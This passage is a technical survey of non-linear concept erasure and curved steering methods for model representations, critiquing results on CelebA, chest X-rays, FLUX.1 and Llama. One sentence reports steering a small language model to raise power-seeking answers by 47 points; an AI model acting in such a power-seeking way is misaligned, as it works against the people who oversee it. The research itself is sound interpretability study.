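The last column averages zero for each value of a, as the theorem requires. But the four numbers are all different, so a small MLP can recover a in every image. Deleting a's axis would have limited any probe to 90% accuracy. In real data, noise would partly blur the four values together.

Such non-linear traces are why MLPs could still detect erased face attributes so well in the tests by He and colleagues. There is no general solution like LEACE's for erasing a concept against non-linear predictors. *LEACE* conjectures that protecting a concept against all such predictors is impossible without damaging the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the representation could hold the concept in encrypted form.

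### Four non-linear erasers

IGBP, one of the methods that Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, use for comparison, replaces INLP's linear classifier with a non-linear probe f, whose score is positive for one class and negative for the other. It moves every representation towards the boundary, where f(z) = 0, then trains a new probe and repeats. The move is a Newton step,

z − f(z)g/|g|²,

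where g is the gradient of f at z. Suppose f(z) = |z|² − 4, which is positive outside a circle of radius 2. The first step takes (3, 0) to (2.17, 0) and (1, 0) to (2.5, 0), and the second takes them to (2.01, 0) and (2.05, 0). Points from both classes end up near the circle, but a new probe may still find a difference between them, and nothing guarantees that the rounds ever remove it.

Obliviator, from Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, targets statistical dependence directly. LEACE sets the covariance between the concept and each coordinate to zero. The *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC) extends this to non-linear functions of the coordinates, such as the square that reveals a difference in spread. One estimates it from n images as

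trace(KHLH)/n²,

where K holds the similarity of every pair of representations, L holds the similarity of every pair of labels, and H subtracts averages. The result is large when images with similar representations tend to have the same label. With a suitable measure of similarity, such as a Gaussian function of distance, the true HSIC is zero only if the representation and the concept are independent, in which case no probe of any kind can succeed.

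No formula gives the best eraser under this criterion, so Obliviator alternates between two steps:

1. It trains a small network to lower the HSIC between its output and the concept. The training also rewards a high HSIC between the output and the original representation, the network's current input and, if available, the labels of a task worth preserving.
2. Among functions of that output that have no covariance with the concept, it finds those most closely related to the information worth preserving. Their values become the input to the next network.

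Akbari and colleagues erase the concept gradually because the two goals in the first step compete, and a single round of training is likely to end in a poor compromise. They also explain that older kernel methods fall short because they map representations into a space of non-linear functions and erase the concept only linearly there, so a predictor that is non-linear in that space may still recover it. Obliviator's second step can change the number of output coordinates, so its result may not fit back into the model.

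Density matching keeps the linear operation but chooses the subspace by a non-linear criterion. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) use gradient descent to search for a projection zUUᵀ onto r dimensions that makes the whole distribution of representations the same for every value of the concept. They measure the mismatch with the *maximum mean discrepancy*. For two classes, this is the average similarity of pairs within the first class, plus that within the second, minus twice the average similarity of pairs across classes. With Gaussian similarity, it is zero only if the distributions are identical. Because they had difficulty removing strong linear signals this way, their better version applies a form of LEACE first.

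Their results come from text and show what it takes for a projection to stop an MLP from recovering a concept. An MLP identified a person's gender from BERT's representations of short biographies 99.4% of the time, compared with 53.5% for guessing.

| Dimensions kept, of 768 | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

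A projection can thus remove non-linear information almost completely, but here it had to discard at least four fifths of the dimensions. Saillenfest and Lemberger regard this as a limit of linear maps for concepts that a model encodes non-linearly. Any eraser would cause part of the loss, because gender and profession are correlated.

The fourth approach, from *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026), comes with a theorem. It trains an encoder that turns a representation z into a code q, and a decoder that rebuilds z from q and the true value of the concept c. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a multiple of the HSIC between q and c. Because the decoder receives c separately, q doesn't need to contain it.

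The theorem assumes that z is a function of c and some other content u, that different pairs (u, c) give different representations, and that u and c are independent. If the reconstruction is perfect and q is independent of c, then q holds as much information about z as any code independent of c can. A code independent of c holds the same information about z whether or not c is known, so it can't hold more than the information left in z once c is known. Perfect reconstruction means that q and c together determine z, so q holds all of that remaining information.

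This works in cases where linear operations fail. In the umbrella and door example, the code can be the class of object, and the decoder places openness on the right axis for that class. For c = ab, the code can be a alone, and the decoder recovers b as the product ac. The representation (a, b) held two bits and the code holds one, a loss that is unavoidable if the product is to be hidden.

The guarantee applies to the ideal end point, which training may not reach. It also assumes that u and c are independent, a strong assumption that fails for gender and profession. Simai and colleagues varied the dependence between u and c in a simulation and found that small departures from independence caused only small losses in erasure. They also report a better trade-off than Obliviator's. Their experiments, like those with density matching, use representations from language models.

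| Method | Form of the edit | Guarantee | Does the result fit back into the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | One linear map with an offset | No linear probe succeeds on the fitting data | Yes |
| INLP | Repeated linear projections | None for a fixed number of rounds | Yes |
| IGBP | Repeated steps to a probe's boundary | None | Yes |
| Obliviator | A chain of trained networks | Independence if HSIC reaches zero | Not always |
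| Density matching | One linear projection | Independence if the discrepancy reaches zero | Yes |
| Conditional encoder–decoder | A code in a separate space | Maximum information kept, under ideal conditions | Only after decoding |

One could use the encoder–decoder's result inside a model by decoding every code with the same value of c, such as "closed" for every umbrella and door. If the code is independent of the concept, the decoded vector is too.

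### MANCE: small steps along the manifold

A gradient step such as IGBP's can point in any direction, so the edited vector may be unlike anything the model produces. Avitan and colleagues propose the *manifold constraint hypothesis* that, of two edits with the same effect on a concept, the one that stays on the manifold of natural representations does less damage to other concepts.

Their method, MANCE (manifold-aware concept erasure), approximates the manifold near each representation by its tangent space. It runs for 60 rounds, and in each round it edits every representation z as follows:

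1. Take an MLP probe for the concept. MANCE retrains this probe from scratch every eight rounds, because removing the most obvious signal may expose another.
2. Find the nearest neighbours of z among the original, unedited representations.
3. Subtract the neighbours' mean from each of them, apply singular value decomposition to the resulting table, and keep the first r directions. These span the estimated tangent space. The number r comes from an estimate of the data's dimension and is at least 8.
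4. Compute the gradient of the probe's output at z and project it onto the tangent space. Multiply its coordinate along each direction by that direction's singular value, which favours directions in which the neighbours are widely spread. Scale the result to length 1 and call it u.
5. Replace z by z − λ(z·u)u, where λ is the largest number up to 64 that moves z by no more than a tenth of its average distance to its neighbours.

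Suppose z = (3, 2), its neighbours lie along a horizontal line at an average distance of 1, and the gradient is (0.6, 0.8). The tangent direction is (1, 0), so u = (1, 0) and z moves to (2.9, 2), which is still on the line. A step of the same length against the full gradient would end at (2.94, 1.92), off the line.

In the last formula, the sign of z·u sets the direction of the move, so a point at (−3, 2) with the same gradient moves to (−2.9, 2), which raises the probe's score instead of lowering it. A small λ pulls points on both sides towards zero along u, but any λ above 2 carries a point past zero and leaves it further from zero than it started. The average λ in the text experiments was 29.31. Many steps are therefore limited pushes along the manifold rather than removals of a component, and repeated probing is needed to show whether they add up to erasure.

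MANCE doesn't change the number of coordinates. The full version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then removes the two directions in which the variance differs most between the classes, so only subtler differences are left for MANCE's loop. MANCE++ is much slower than LEACE, taking 475 seconds to fit and apply on one language-model task where LEACE took 3.7. Editing a new input also requires another search for neighbours among the stored originals.

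### The tests on CLIP's face representations

Avitan and colleagues tested the erasers on CLIP's final-layer representations of CelebA faces, erasing each of the 40 attributes in turn. For each attribute they used 1,200 training, 300 validation and 300 test images. They defined leakage as the accuracy of a new MLP probe minus the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer.

To measure damage, they trained probes for five other attributes, the *controls*, and set a limit on how far the probes' average accuracy could fall. For methods with many steps, they reported the step within the limit that had the least leakage. *Coverage* is the number of attributes for which a method had at least one step within the limit. They ran everything twice, once using the five attributes least correlated with the erased one as controls and once using the five most correlated.

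The table gives the average leakage in percentage points, with coverage out of 40 in brackets.

| Method | Least correlated, budget 1 | Least correlated, budget 3 | Most correlated, budget 1 | Most correlated, budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 6.6 (39) | 6.4 (40) | 3.9 (20) | 6.2 (37) |
| INLP | 5.5 (40) | 5.5 (40) | 5.8 (40) | 5.6 (40) |
| IGBP | 5.8 (36) | 5.3 (40) | 7.0 (40) | 5.6 (40) |
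| Obliviator | 0.0 (15) | 0.0 (29) | 0.0 (2) | 0.0 (15) |
| MANCE | 1.2 (40) | 1.3 (40) | 4.3 (40) | 2.9 (40) |
| MANCE++ | 0.7 (39) | 0.0 (40) | 0.5 (19) | 2.6 (34) |

LEACE, INLP and IGBP left 4–7 points. Obliviator left nothing measurable, but often only by damaging the controls more than the budget allowed. MANCE++ came close to zero for many more attributes. Its advantage shrinks as the budget grows. With correlated controls and a budget of 10 points, Obliviator erased all 34 attributes it covered to within half a point, while MANCE++ covered all 40 and erased 36 of them to within half a point.

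The results behind these averages vary widely by attribute. After LEACE, with the least correlated controls and a budget of 3, the MLP still beat guessing the more common answer by 40 percentage points for wearing lipstick, 37 for being male and 30 for smiling, but by at most half a point for 16 of the 40 attributes. Such guessing is right at least half the time, so the MLP was still right about lipstick in at least 90% of test images.

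The low numbers don't necessarily mean that LEACE worked, because a rare attribute can show almost no leakage when measured by accuracy and still be easy to detect. He and colleagues dropped six of the 40 attributes because fewer than 5% of faces had them. But suppose 5% of faces have an attribute, and a probe ranks a face with it above one without it 90% of the time. If the probe's scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, the best threshold beats always answering "no" by only 0.6 points, or about two images out of 300.

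For common attributes, an accuracy near 50% on 300 images has a standard error of 2.9 points, about as large as some of the differences in the table. The budgets are small too, since one point on five controls is 15 predictions out of 1,500. Avitan and colleagues also appear to have chosen the reported step on the test images themselves. Picking the lowest of up to 60 noisy measurements makes leakage look smaller than it is, which favours methods with many steps over LEACE, which has only one.

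The probe that measured leakage was also fairly weak. It had 128 hidden units and 200 training steps, against 512 and 800 for the probe that MANCE used to guide its edits. One of the paper's language-model results shows that such a probe can miss a concept. After LEACE erased gender from Gemma-3-12B, the probe's accuracy was 53.9%, the same as guessing. After a further projection removed two more directions, accuracy was 60.6%. A projection can't add information, so the first probe must have failed to learn something that was there. With 2,400 test examples, this gap is unlikely to be chance.

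These tests also don't show how a vision model would behave with the edited vectors. The representations came from CLIP's last layer, so no later layer processed them. The tests measure what a probe can recover, not whether edits along the manifold disturb a model's computation less.

### Does the tangent constraint help?

To isolate the effect of the tangent space, Avitan and colleagues ran a variant of MANCE++ that follows the probe's full gradient. They emphasize the results on text. Across 13 language models and three concepts, the variant left 6–10 points of leakage, while MANCE++ left 0–1.6. They also ran the variant on CelebA.

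| CelebA controls and budget | Without the constraint | MANCE++ |
|---|---|---|
| Least correlated, 1 point | 1.4 (20) | 0.7 (39) |
| Least correlated, 10 points | 0.4 (40) | 0.0 (40) |
| Most correlated, 1 point | 2.2 (3) | 0.5 (19) |
| Most correlated, 3 points | 7.4 (20) | 2.6 (34) |
| Most correlated, 10 points | 4.7 (40) | 1.7 (40) |

The difference is large when the controls are correlated or the budget is tight, as the hypothesis predicts, and nearly vanishes otherwise. But the variant also removes the limit on each step and uses λ = 29.31, the average from the text experiments, for every representation.

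Two methods with the same average λ can move representations by different amounts. Suppose two representations are each allowed to move by at most 1 and have components of 0.02 and 1 along u. MANCE uses λ = 50 for the first and λ = 1 for the second, so each moves by 1. If the variant applied the same formula with the average, 25.5, to both, they would move by 0.51 and 25.5. A step of 25.5 could damage the controls whether it was on the manifold or off it. Part of MANCE's benefit may therefore come from limiting the step. A fairer comparison would keep the limit and remove only the projection onto the tangent space.

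With 1,200 images in 768 dimensions, a face's nearest neighbours may also be far away, in which case the space they span only roughly approximates the manifold. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate gets worse where data are sparse or the manifold is strongly curved.

### The cost of erasure

With correlated controls, MANCE++ left 37 points of leakage for being male at budgets of both 3 and 5 points. This was no better than LEACE, but no eraser could have removed all information about sex within those budgets. The correlation between being male and wearing lipstick in CelebA is about −0.8. Suppose for simplicity that half the faces are male and half wear lipstick, so that 90% of women and 10% of men wear it. If a representation holds no information about sex, any predictor that uses it must predict lipstick equally often for men and women. If it predicts lipstick for half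 of each group, it is wrong for at least 40% of the women and at least 40% of the men, so its accuracy is at most 60%, and no other rate of predicting lipstick raises that limit.

In general, completely erasing one evenly split attribute limits the accuracy for another to 1 − |r|/2, where r is their correlation. A fall from 90% to 60% on lipstick alone would lower the average of five controls by 6 points. This limit applies to both linear and non-linear erasers, even one that stays perfectly on the manifold. Some of the loss appears when only a single direction is removed. With correlated controls, LEACE exceeded the allowed 1-point drop for half of the attributes.

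He and colleagues prove a related limit on what erasure can hide. Call the label that the representation should still predict the *task*. Suppose that, among images with the same task label, the erased concept makes no difference to the mean representation. Let m₁ and m₀ be the means for the two task labels. Over the whole data set, the means for c = 1 and c = 0 then differ by

β(m₁ − m₀),

where β is the share of images with task label 1 when c = 1, minus that share when c = 0. LEACE makes this difference zero. If the task and the concept are associated, β isn't zero, so m₁ must equal m₀ and a linear probe can no longer predict the task. An eraser that equalizes the means overall while preserving a linear task signal must therefore leave linear information about the concept within at least one task class.

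Non-linear erasure also has this limitation. If a representation is completely independent of the concept but still informative about a task associated with that concept, the representation must depend on the concept within at least one task class. Someone who knows the task label can then learn more about the concept from the representation.

A study by He and colleagues shows the practical consequences, using 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, a sign of earlier treatment. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. The table shows how often probes ranked a pair of images correctly. The probes used representations from RAD-DINO, a vision transformer trained on chest X-rays. *Task-conditional LEACE*, the team's alternative, equalizes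 the means within each task class rather than over the whole data set.

| Probe | No erasure | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, for a collapsed lung | 90.7% | 73.1% | 86.5% |
| MLP, for a collapsed lung | 91.8% | 89.7% | 90.3% |
| Best probe for a tube, within each diagnosis | 87.0% | 77.1% | 76.7% |

LEACE lowered the linear probe's score on the diagnosis by 17.6 points, while the conditional version lowered it by 4.2 points and hid the tube about equally well within each diagnosis. Most of LEACE's extra loss came from hiding the association between the tube and the diagnosis, which anyone who knows the diagnosis can already use. On CelebA, where most pairs of attributes are only weakly associated, the average difference in loss between the two methods was small and not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. LEACE left 92–97% of the original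 within-class leakage there, and the conditional version removed only slightly more, because an MLP can use the information that both methods leave in place.

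## Steering along curved paths instead of straight lines

Unlike erasure, which only has to remove a concept's value, steering has to replace it with another. Steering with a fixed vector v moves a representation z to z + αv, so z travels along a straight line as the strength α grows. This line can join two values of a concept without passing through the values between them. A concept is *linearly traversable* if a straight path from one value to another passes through the intermediate values in order, and linearly separable concepts do not always have this property.

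Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, give a clear example of a concept that is separable but not traversable, though in a language model. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model learned to predict further numbers with about the right mean and spread. Linear probes on the model's representations identified which of nine means, from 300 to 700, a list had, with 87–99% accuracy depending on the layer. The researchers then moved representations in a straight line from the average representation for lists with mean 300 towards the average for lists with mean 700. All the lists had a standard deviation of 100, but when the steered predictions centred on 500, their spread was much wider. A curved path through the average representations for the intermediate means kept the spread much closer to 100.

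### Halfway along a chord

The circle of hues shows where such side effects come from. If red is at (1, 0) and green is 120 degrees away at (−0.5, 0.87), the straight line between them is a chord with its midpoint at (0.25, 0.43). The midpoint's angle is 60 degrees, which is yellow, the correct intermediate hue. But its distance from the centre is only 0.5, compared with 1 for red and green. For two hues φ degrees apart, the midpoint's distance from the centre is cos(φ/2), which is 0.87 for hues 60 degrees apart and zero for opposite hues.

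The hue also changes at an uneven rate. If two hues are 170 degrees apart, the first 40% of the chord changes the hue by only 19 degrees, the next 20% changes it by 133 degrees, and the last 40% changes it by another 19. Someone who raised the steering strength in equal steps would see the hue hardly change, then jump, then hardly change again.

Some image generators do arrange colour this way. FLUX.1 is a *diffusion model*, which generates an image by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. It works on compressed images, and a separate network called a variational autoencoder (VAE) converts these to and from pixels. *The Latent Color Subspace* (2026) passed 400 plain-coloured images through FLUX's VAE and found that three directions held all the variance. One ran from dark to light, and the other two formed a plane in which the angle gave the hue and the distance from the centre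 gave the saturation. Three other VAEs had a similar layout. *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models* (2025) also found hue on a circle in an older generator, where the circular correlation between the angle and the true hue had a magnitude of 0.69.

In such a space, the straight line from red to green passes through a dull yellow, so a change meant to affect only hue also changes saturation. The path still stays within the set of natural representations, because dull yellow is an ordinary colour. Gradually rotating the plane, which is still a linear operation, changes the hue without changing the saturation.

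The shape of the path also doesn't matter if only its end does, as when one replaces the original colour's vector with the target's. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) does this with an MLP that takes an image region's current and target colours and predicts the shift along three colour directions. The shift depends on both colours, but this isn't evidence of curvature, because subtracting one vector from the other would also give a shift that depends on both.

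### Curved editing in image generators before 2025

Curved editing paths predate the current debate about linear representations. A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) turns a random *latent vector* into an image, and early editing methods added a fixed vector to the latent vector to make a face smile or look older. *Deep Curvilinear Editing* (Aoshima and Matsubara, 2022) describes how researchers then found that changing the same attribute can require different directions in different parts of the latent space. Methods such as WarpedGANSpace therefore learned a direction for every position and followed these directions in small steps.

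This meant the result could depend on the order of the edits, a problem that never arises when every edit adds a fixed vector. Suppose one edit adds (1, 0) and another rotates the plane by 90 degrees. Starting from (1, 0), adding and then rotating gives (0, 2), while rotating and then adding gives (1, 1).

Aoshima and Matsubara's solution was to learn an invertible map f from the latent space to a second space in which every attribute has its own straight axis. An edit of attribute k by an amount t is

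z′ = f⁻¹(f(z) + t·e_k),

where e_k is the unit vector along axis k. The path is curved in the latent space, but the edits are additions in the second space, so their order doesn't matter. On faces from the generator StyleGAN2, reversing the order of two edits changed the measured attributes by 1.3–11.4% with WarpedGANSpace and by less than 0.7% with fixed vectors or the new method.

The curved edits also preserved the person's identity better on average. Over six attributes, the mean identity error was 24.9% for fixed vectors, 24.5% for WarpedGANSpace and 16.1% for the new method. (The averages printed in the paper, 29.9%, 29.3% and 19.2%, are too high, apparently because the sum of six errors was divided by five.) Most of the advantage over fixed vectors came from the hair fringe, where the error fell from 47.4% to 6.0%. Without that attribute, the averages would be 20.4% for fixed vectors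 and 18.1% for the new method. For gender, the fixed vector did better, at 5.5% against 15.4%.

Early work on diffusion models had similarly mixed results. *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023) compared straight, spherical and shortest paths between images and concluded that the latent space is curved. But it also found single directions that produced the same kind of change, such as age or rotation, in many different images.

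### KANSteer: one curve through five levels

Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, apply the idea to the layers inside a generator. They argue that intermediate states matter more for images than for concepts like weekdays, because wavy hair lies between straight and curly hair, but nothing lies between Thursday and Friday.

For each concept, Butt and colleagues chose five ordered levels, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair. They inserted each level into the same prompt and generated all five images from the same starting noise, so that the images shared much of their other content. FLUX.1, a transformer, processes an image of this size as 4,096 patches. For each patch, they recorded the 3,072 numbers that one layer, block 18, adds to the patch's vector. Setting this layer's whole contribution to zero removed the requested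 attribute from the images, which is good evidence that the layer helps produce it.

Their method, KANSteer, assumes that the recorded vector for level k is

x_k ≈ b + γ(t_k),

where b is the content that the five images share, γ is a curve, and t_k is the position of level k along the curve. It works as follows:

1. An encoder e turns a vector x into a single number, its coordinate on the curve.
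2. A decoder γ turns a coordinate into a point on the curve. Each of the point's 3,072 entries is a separate smooth function of the coordinate. Networks built from learned one-variable functions are called Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, hence the method's name.
3. For every pair of levels i < j, training makes γ(e(x_j)) − γ(e(x_i)) as close as possible to the real difference x_j − x_i. It also penalizes coordinates that are in the wrong order.
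4. To steer by an amount α, the method replaces x by x + γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x)).

If the curve is a straight line, γ(t) = c + tw, the last step adds αw to every vector, which is ordinary steering. On a curved path, the added vector depends on the starting position. For the hue circle, γ(t) = (cos t, sin t), a step of 120 degrees reaches the right hue by adding (−1.5, 0.87) to red but (0, −1.73) to green.

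Butt and colleagues fitted the curves on FLUX.1-schnell, a fast version of the model, using one denoising step. They then reused the curves with four steps and on FLUX.1-dev, which takes 50. They compared KANSteer with a single fixed vector on three main measures:

- *Directional CLIP* is the cosine between the change in the image and the change in the text, both measured in CLIP's space. Higher is better.
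- *FID* measures how far the steered images, as a group, differ from images that the model generates directly from the prompts. Lower is better.
- *Unexplained displacement* is the share of the real differences between levels that the fitted line or curve fails to reproduce.

In the table, the first number in each pair is for the fixed vector and the second is for KANSteer.

| Setting | Directional CLIP | FID | Unexplained displacement |
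|---|---|---|---|
| Schnell, one step | 0.108 → 0.170 | 47.9 → 28.6 | 0.619 → 0.467 |
| Schnell, four steps | 0.086 → 0.149 | 38.2 → 28.3 | 0.491 → 0.453 |
| Dev | 0.053 → 0.110 | 46.7 → 33.8 | 0.544 → 0.481 |
| Schnell, fitted on the first three levels only | 0.050 → 0.110 | 89.1 → 61.7 | 0.694 → 0.547 |

With the fixed vector, hair tended to stay straight and then suddenly curl, much as hue changes unevenly along a chord. KANSteer produced wavy hair between straight and curly.

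The size of the improvement varied by concept. The next table gives directional CLIP scores for one-step generation at the middle and last levels, again with the fixed vector listed first.

| Concept | Middle level | Last level |
|---|---|---|
| Hair curliness | Wavy: 0.124 → 0.209 | Coily: 0.139 → 0.283 |
| Human age | Young adult: 0.056 → 0.084 | Elderly: 0.256 → 0.314 |
| Facial expression | Neutral: −0.010 → 0.093 | Laughing: 0.177 → 0.195 |
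| Butterfly life cycle | Chrysalis: 0.031 → 0.054 | Spread butterfly: 0.012 → 0.108 |
| Season | Autumn: 0.155 → 0.098 | Deep winter: 0.194 → 0.303 |

Butt and colleagues describe the path for age as nearly straight, and the fixed vector reaches the target there. The path for hair curliness bends much more, and KANSteer's lead over the fixed vector is larger, but the fixed vector did better for autumn.

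### How much of the gain comes from the curve

These results are good evidence that KANSteer works better than one fixed vector in FLUX.1, but weaker evidence that it works better because it follows a curve.

In eight of the ten concepts with one-step figures, KANSteer's lead over straight steering in directional CLIP was larger at the last level than at the middle one. This suggests that missing the intermediate levels is not the only fault of straight steering. If it were, the lead should vanish at the last level, because a straight line from the first level to the last ends there however much the true path bends. For the butterfly, the fixed vector barely moved the image towards its target.

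Something else must therefore contribute. A fixed vector pushes every patch equally, including the plain background, while KANSteer reads each patch's coordinate first and can push a patch of hair further than a patch of wall. Butt and colleagues seem to have fitted the fixed vector to all five levels. If so, it is a compromise between them and may not point exactly at the last one.

The experiment did not compare KANSteer with a piecewise-linear path made of four straight segments joining the average representations of the five levels. Such a path would pass through every average exactly, using only vector addition. Without that comparison, the experiment supports using examples of the intermediate levels, but it doesn't show that the path between them has to be smooth.

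With one step, the curve still leaves 47% of the displacement between levels unexplained, compared with 62% for the line. With four steps, the two differ by only 4 percentage points. Part of the unexplained displacement probably reflects differences between patches and images that no single curve could capture.

The paper's measure of bending also needs care, because the paper refers to a defining equation that it doesn't contain. For each intermediate level, Butt and colleagues report a "residual norm", which is 0 if the displacement from the first level lies along the line to the last level and 1 if it is perpendicular to that line. The residual norm always exceeded 0.4 and typically exceeded 0.7. They conclude that at most 30% of the displacement lies along the line, but that percentage depends on the missing definition.

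| Reported value | Share along the line if the value is a ratio of squared lengths | Share of squared length along the line if the value is a ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 51% |

The word "norm" suggests a ratio of lengths. 30% can't be the best case on either reading, because some levels may have values close to 0.4.

A high residual also doesn't show that the levels lie on a smooth curve. If the five levels had no order, and the model represented each by a vector of the same length, perpendicular to the others, the residual for every intermediate level would be 0.87 as a ratio of lengths, or 0.75 as a ratio of squared lengths. So we would expect values above 0.7 from five unrelated categories as well as from a strongly bent path.

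Butt and colleagues measured the learned curve's shape separately, as the share of its variation that a linear function of the coordinate fails to reproduce. The share reached 25% for hair curliness and 14% for facial expression. These values could indicate strong bending, since a half circle travelled at constant speed would score only 17%. But the measure doesn't distinguish bending from changes in speed, and nearly any path can score as high if its speed varies enough. For example, a perfectly straight path on which position grows with the cube of the coordinate, from −1 to 1, scores 16%.

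The extrapolation test is similarly ambiguous. When Butt and colleagues fitted the curve only to straight, slightly wavy and wavy hair, stronger steering still produced curly and coily hair. But the spline part of the decoder covers only the range of coordinates seen in training. Beyond that range, all 3,072 entries follow the same simple function of the coordinate, each multiplied by its own constant, so the path continues in one fixed direction. There, KANSteer steers linearly, but from a better starting point and in a better direction than the method it was compared with.

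Finally, the experiments used a single prompt template for each concept. All the hair images came from prompts for a young white woman in a white shirt against a plain background, so the results don't show whether the same curve would curl the hair of an old man in a crowd. KANSteer's push depends on the representation only through one coordinate, so the open umbrella and open door from the earlier example would get the same push if they had the same coordinate, although they need perpendicular ones. A curved path addresses directions that change along a concept, which is a different problem from directions that change with the object.

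### Splines through averages

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) use a simpler curve. They average the representations for each value of a concept, such as each weekday, and fit a *cubic spline*, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces, through the averages. To steer from Monday to Thursday, they move along the spline through Tuesday and Wednesday.

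Wurgaft and colleagues ran most of their tests on the language model Llama 3.1 8B. When they steered along a straight line, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, which they call "teleportation". They also measured how far the model's outputs strayed from its normal outputs along each path. On weekdays, the total was 0.34 for the spline and 0.93 for the straight line. On people's ages, it was 5.21 for the spline and 13.49 for the straight line.

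In their most convincing experiment, they worked backward from a natural sequence of outputs and searched for representations that would produce it. They did not use the spline as a target, but the resulting paths still followed it better than a straight line did. The share of variance explained was 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. The model's later layers therefore respond to positions along the spline in the expected order, which makes the spline more than a summary of the averages.

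The one vision test used a small network that predicts the next frame of *Mountain Car*, a simulation in which a car must climb out of a valley. An encoder turns each frame into a vector of 64 numbers. Wurgaft and colleagues steered from the vector for one car position to the vector for another. The predicted frames showed the car moving smoothly up the hill when they followed the spline, but a straight line produced a blurred or ambiguous car that then jumped to its destination.

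Wurgaft and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the spline and distances between the network's "behaviours", compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. However, they calculated behaviour from how close the encoder's vector lay to the average vector for each position, not from the predicted frames. The spline and behaviour distances are not fully independent, because both come from the same averages. The predicted frames are better evidence, although the published example covers one pair of positions in a very simple world.

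### Learned distances and kernels

A spline needs labelled values and a known order. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) try to do without the order by measuring length differently. A *Riemannian metric* defines the length of a small step at each point. Under the ordinary metric, the shortest path is a straight line. If steps that change the model's output more count as longer, the shortest path bends to avoid sudden changes in output. Calculating these lengths from the model is slow, so the researchers train an encoder to make distances between encoded points approximate differences between the model's outputs. They then adjust 50 points along a path to make it as short as possible.

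They tested this only on Llama 3.1 8B, with the same four tasks as Wurgaft and colleagues. The table shows how far outputs differed from normal ones, so lower values are better.

| Task | Number of values | Straight line | Spline | Learned metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 |
| Months | 12 | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 |
| Letters | 22 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| Ages | 91 | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 |

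The learned paths were more natural than the others for weekdays and months and less natural for letters and ages. The spline had almost no advantage over the straight line, which seems to contradict the nearly threefold improvement that Wurgaft and colleagues found. But this re-test is a poor test of which shape is best, because both the straight line and the spline made the target weekday the model's top answer in only 29% of cases.

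Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that the learned paths also had an advantage unrelated to their shape. Their method replaced all 4,096 numbers of the representation, while the other two methods edited only a 64-dimensional part of it.

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song et al., 2026) requires only two labelled classes and no intermediate values. The method maps a representation to a space whose coordinates include products of the original ones, keeps the main directions of variation there (*kernel principal component analysis*), and adds a fixed vector. It then finds a representation in the original space that approximately corresponds to the shifted point. A straight path in the new space thus becomes a curved path in the original.

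For the earlier interaction, c = ab, the usual steering vector is zero, but the class means differ in the product coordinate. The difficulty is mapping a shifted product back to values of a and b. If we start from (1, −1) and shift the product from −1 to +1, the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) fit equally well, and a reconstruction that averaged them would return (0, 0), which belongs to neither class.

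Raval and colleagues first tested the methods on artificial data lying on spheres. The curved method had a large advantage when the surface was strongly curved but no clear advantage when it was nearly flat. They then steered eight traits in two small language models. The curved method had the stronger effect in 10 of the 16 cases, the straight one in 5, and one was a tie. In one model, curved steering raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for straight steering. But it raised a rudeness score by 26 points, compared with 86 for straight steering. These scores measure the size of the effect, not whether intermediate strengths give natural intermediate behaviour.

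| Method | How it finds the path | What it needs | Tests on vision models |
|---|---|---|---|
| KANSteer | Fits one curve to differences between levels | Examples of ordered levels | Three configurations of FLUX.1 |
| Manifold steering | Fits a spline through averages | Labelled values and their order | One small network for Mountain Car |
| Riemannian steering | Finds the shortest path under a learned metric | A list of possible answers and the model's probabilities for them | None |
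| Curveball steering | Adds a fixed vector in a space of products | Two labelled classes | None |

Neither vision test used a large image encoder such as DINOv2 or CLIP. An encoder can't generate a picture of wavy hair from a prompt, so the intermediate examples would have to come from existing images. Renderings of an object under a moving sun, like those that Fel, Jacobs and colleagues used to study DINOv3, would provide such examples in a known order. One could then steer between two sun positions along a straight line, a series of straight segments and a smooth curve, run the remaining layers, and check which path produces representations closest to those of the renderings in between.

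## Invertible non-linear maps, and what a successful intervention proves

A curve through the levels of one concept doesn't help when a feature's direction depends on a different feature. A more general remedy gives the whole representation new coordinates. One learns an invertible map f under which each feature has its own coordinates, makes an ordinary linear edit there, and returns through the inverse:

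z′ = f⁻¹(edit(f(z)))

If f is multiplication by a matrix, it is the change of basis that separates oblique directions. Aoshima and Matsubara's face editor used a non-linear f and made edits by adding a fixed vector. But the more flexible f is, the weaker a successful edit is as evidence about the model, because the success may be due to f itself.

### An explicit map for umbrellas and doors

In the earlier example, the representation (x, y) is (t, 0) for an umbrella and (0, t) for a door, where t is +1 for open and −1 for closed. Let

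u = x + y,  w = (x − y)·s(u),

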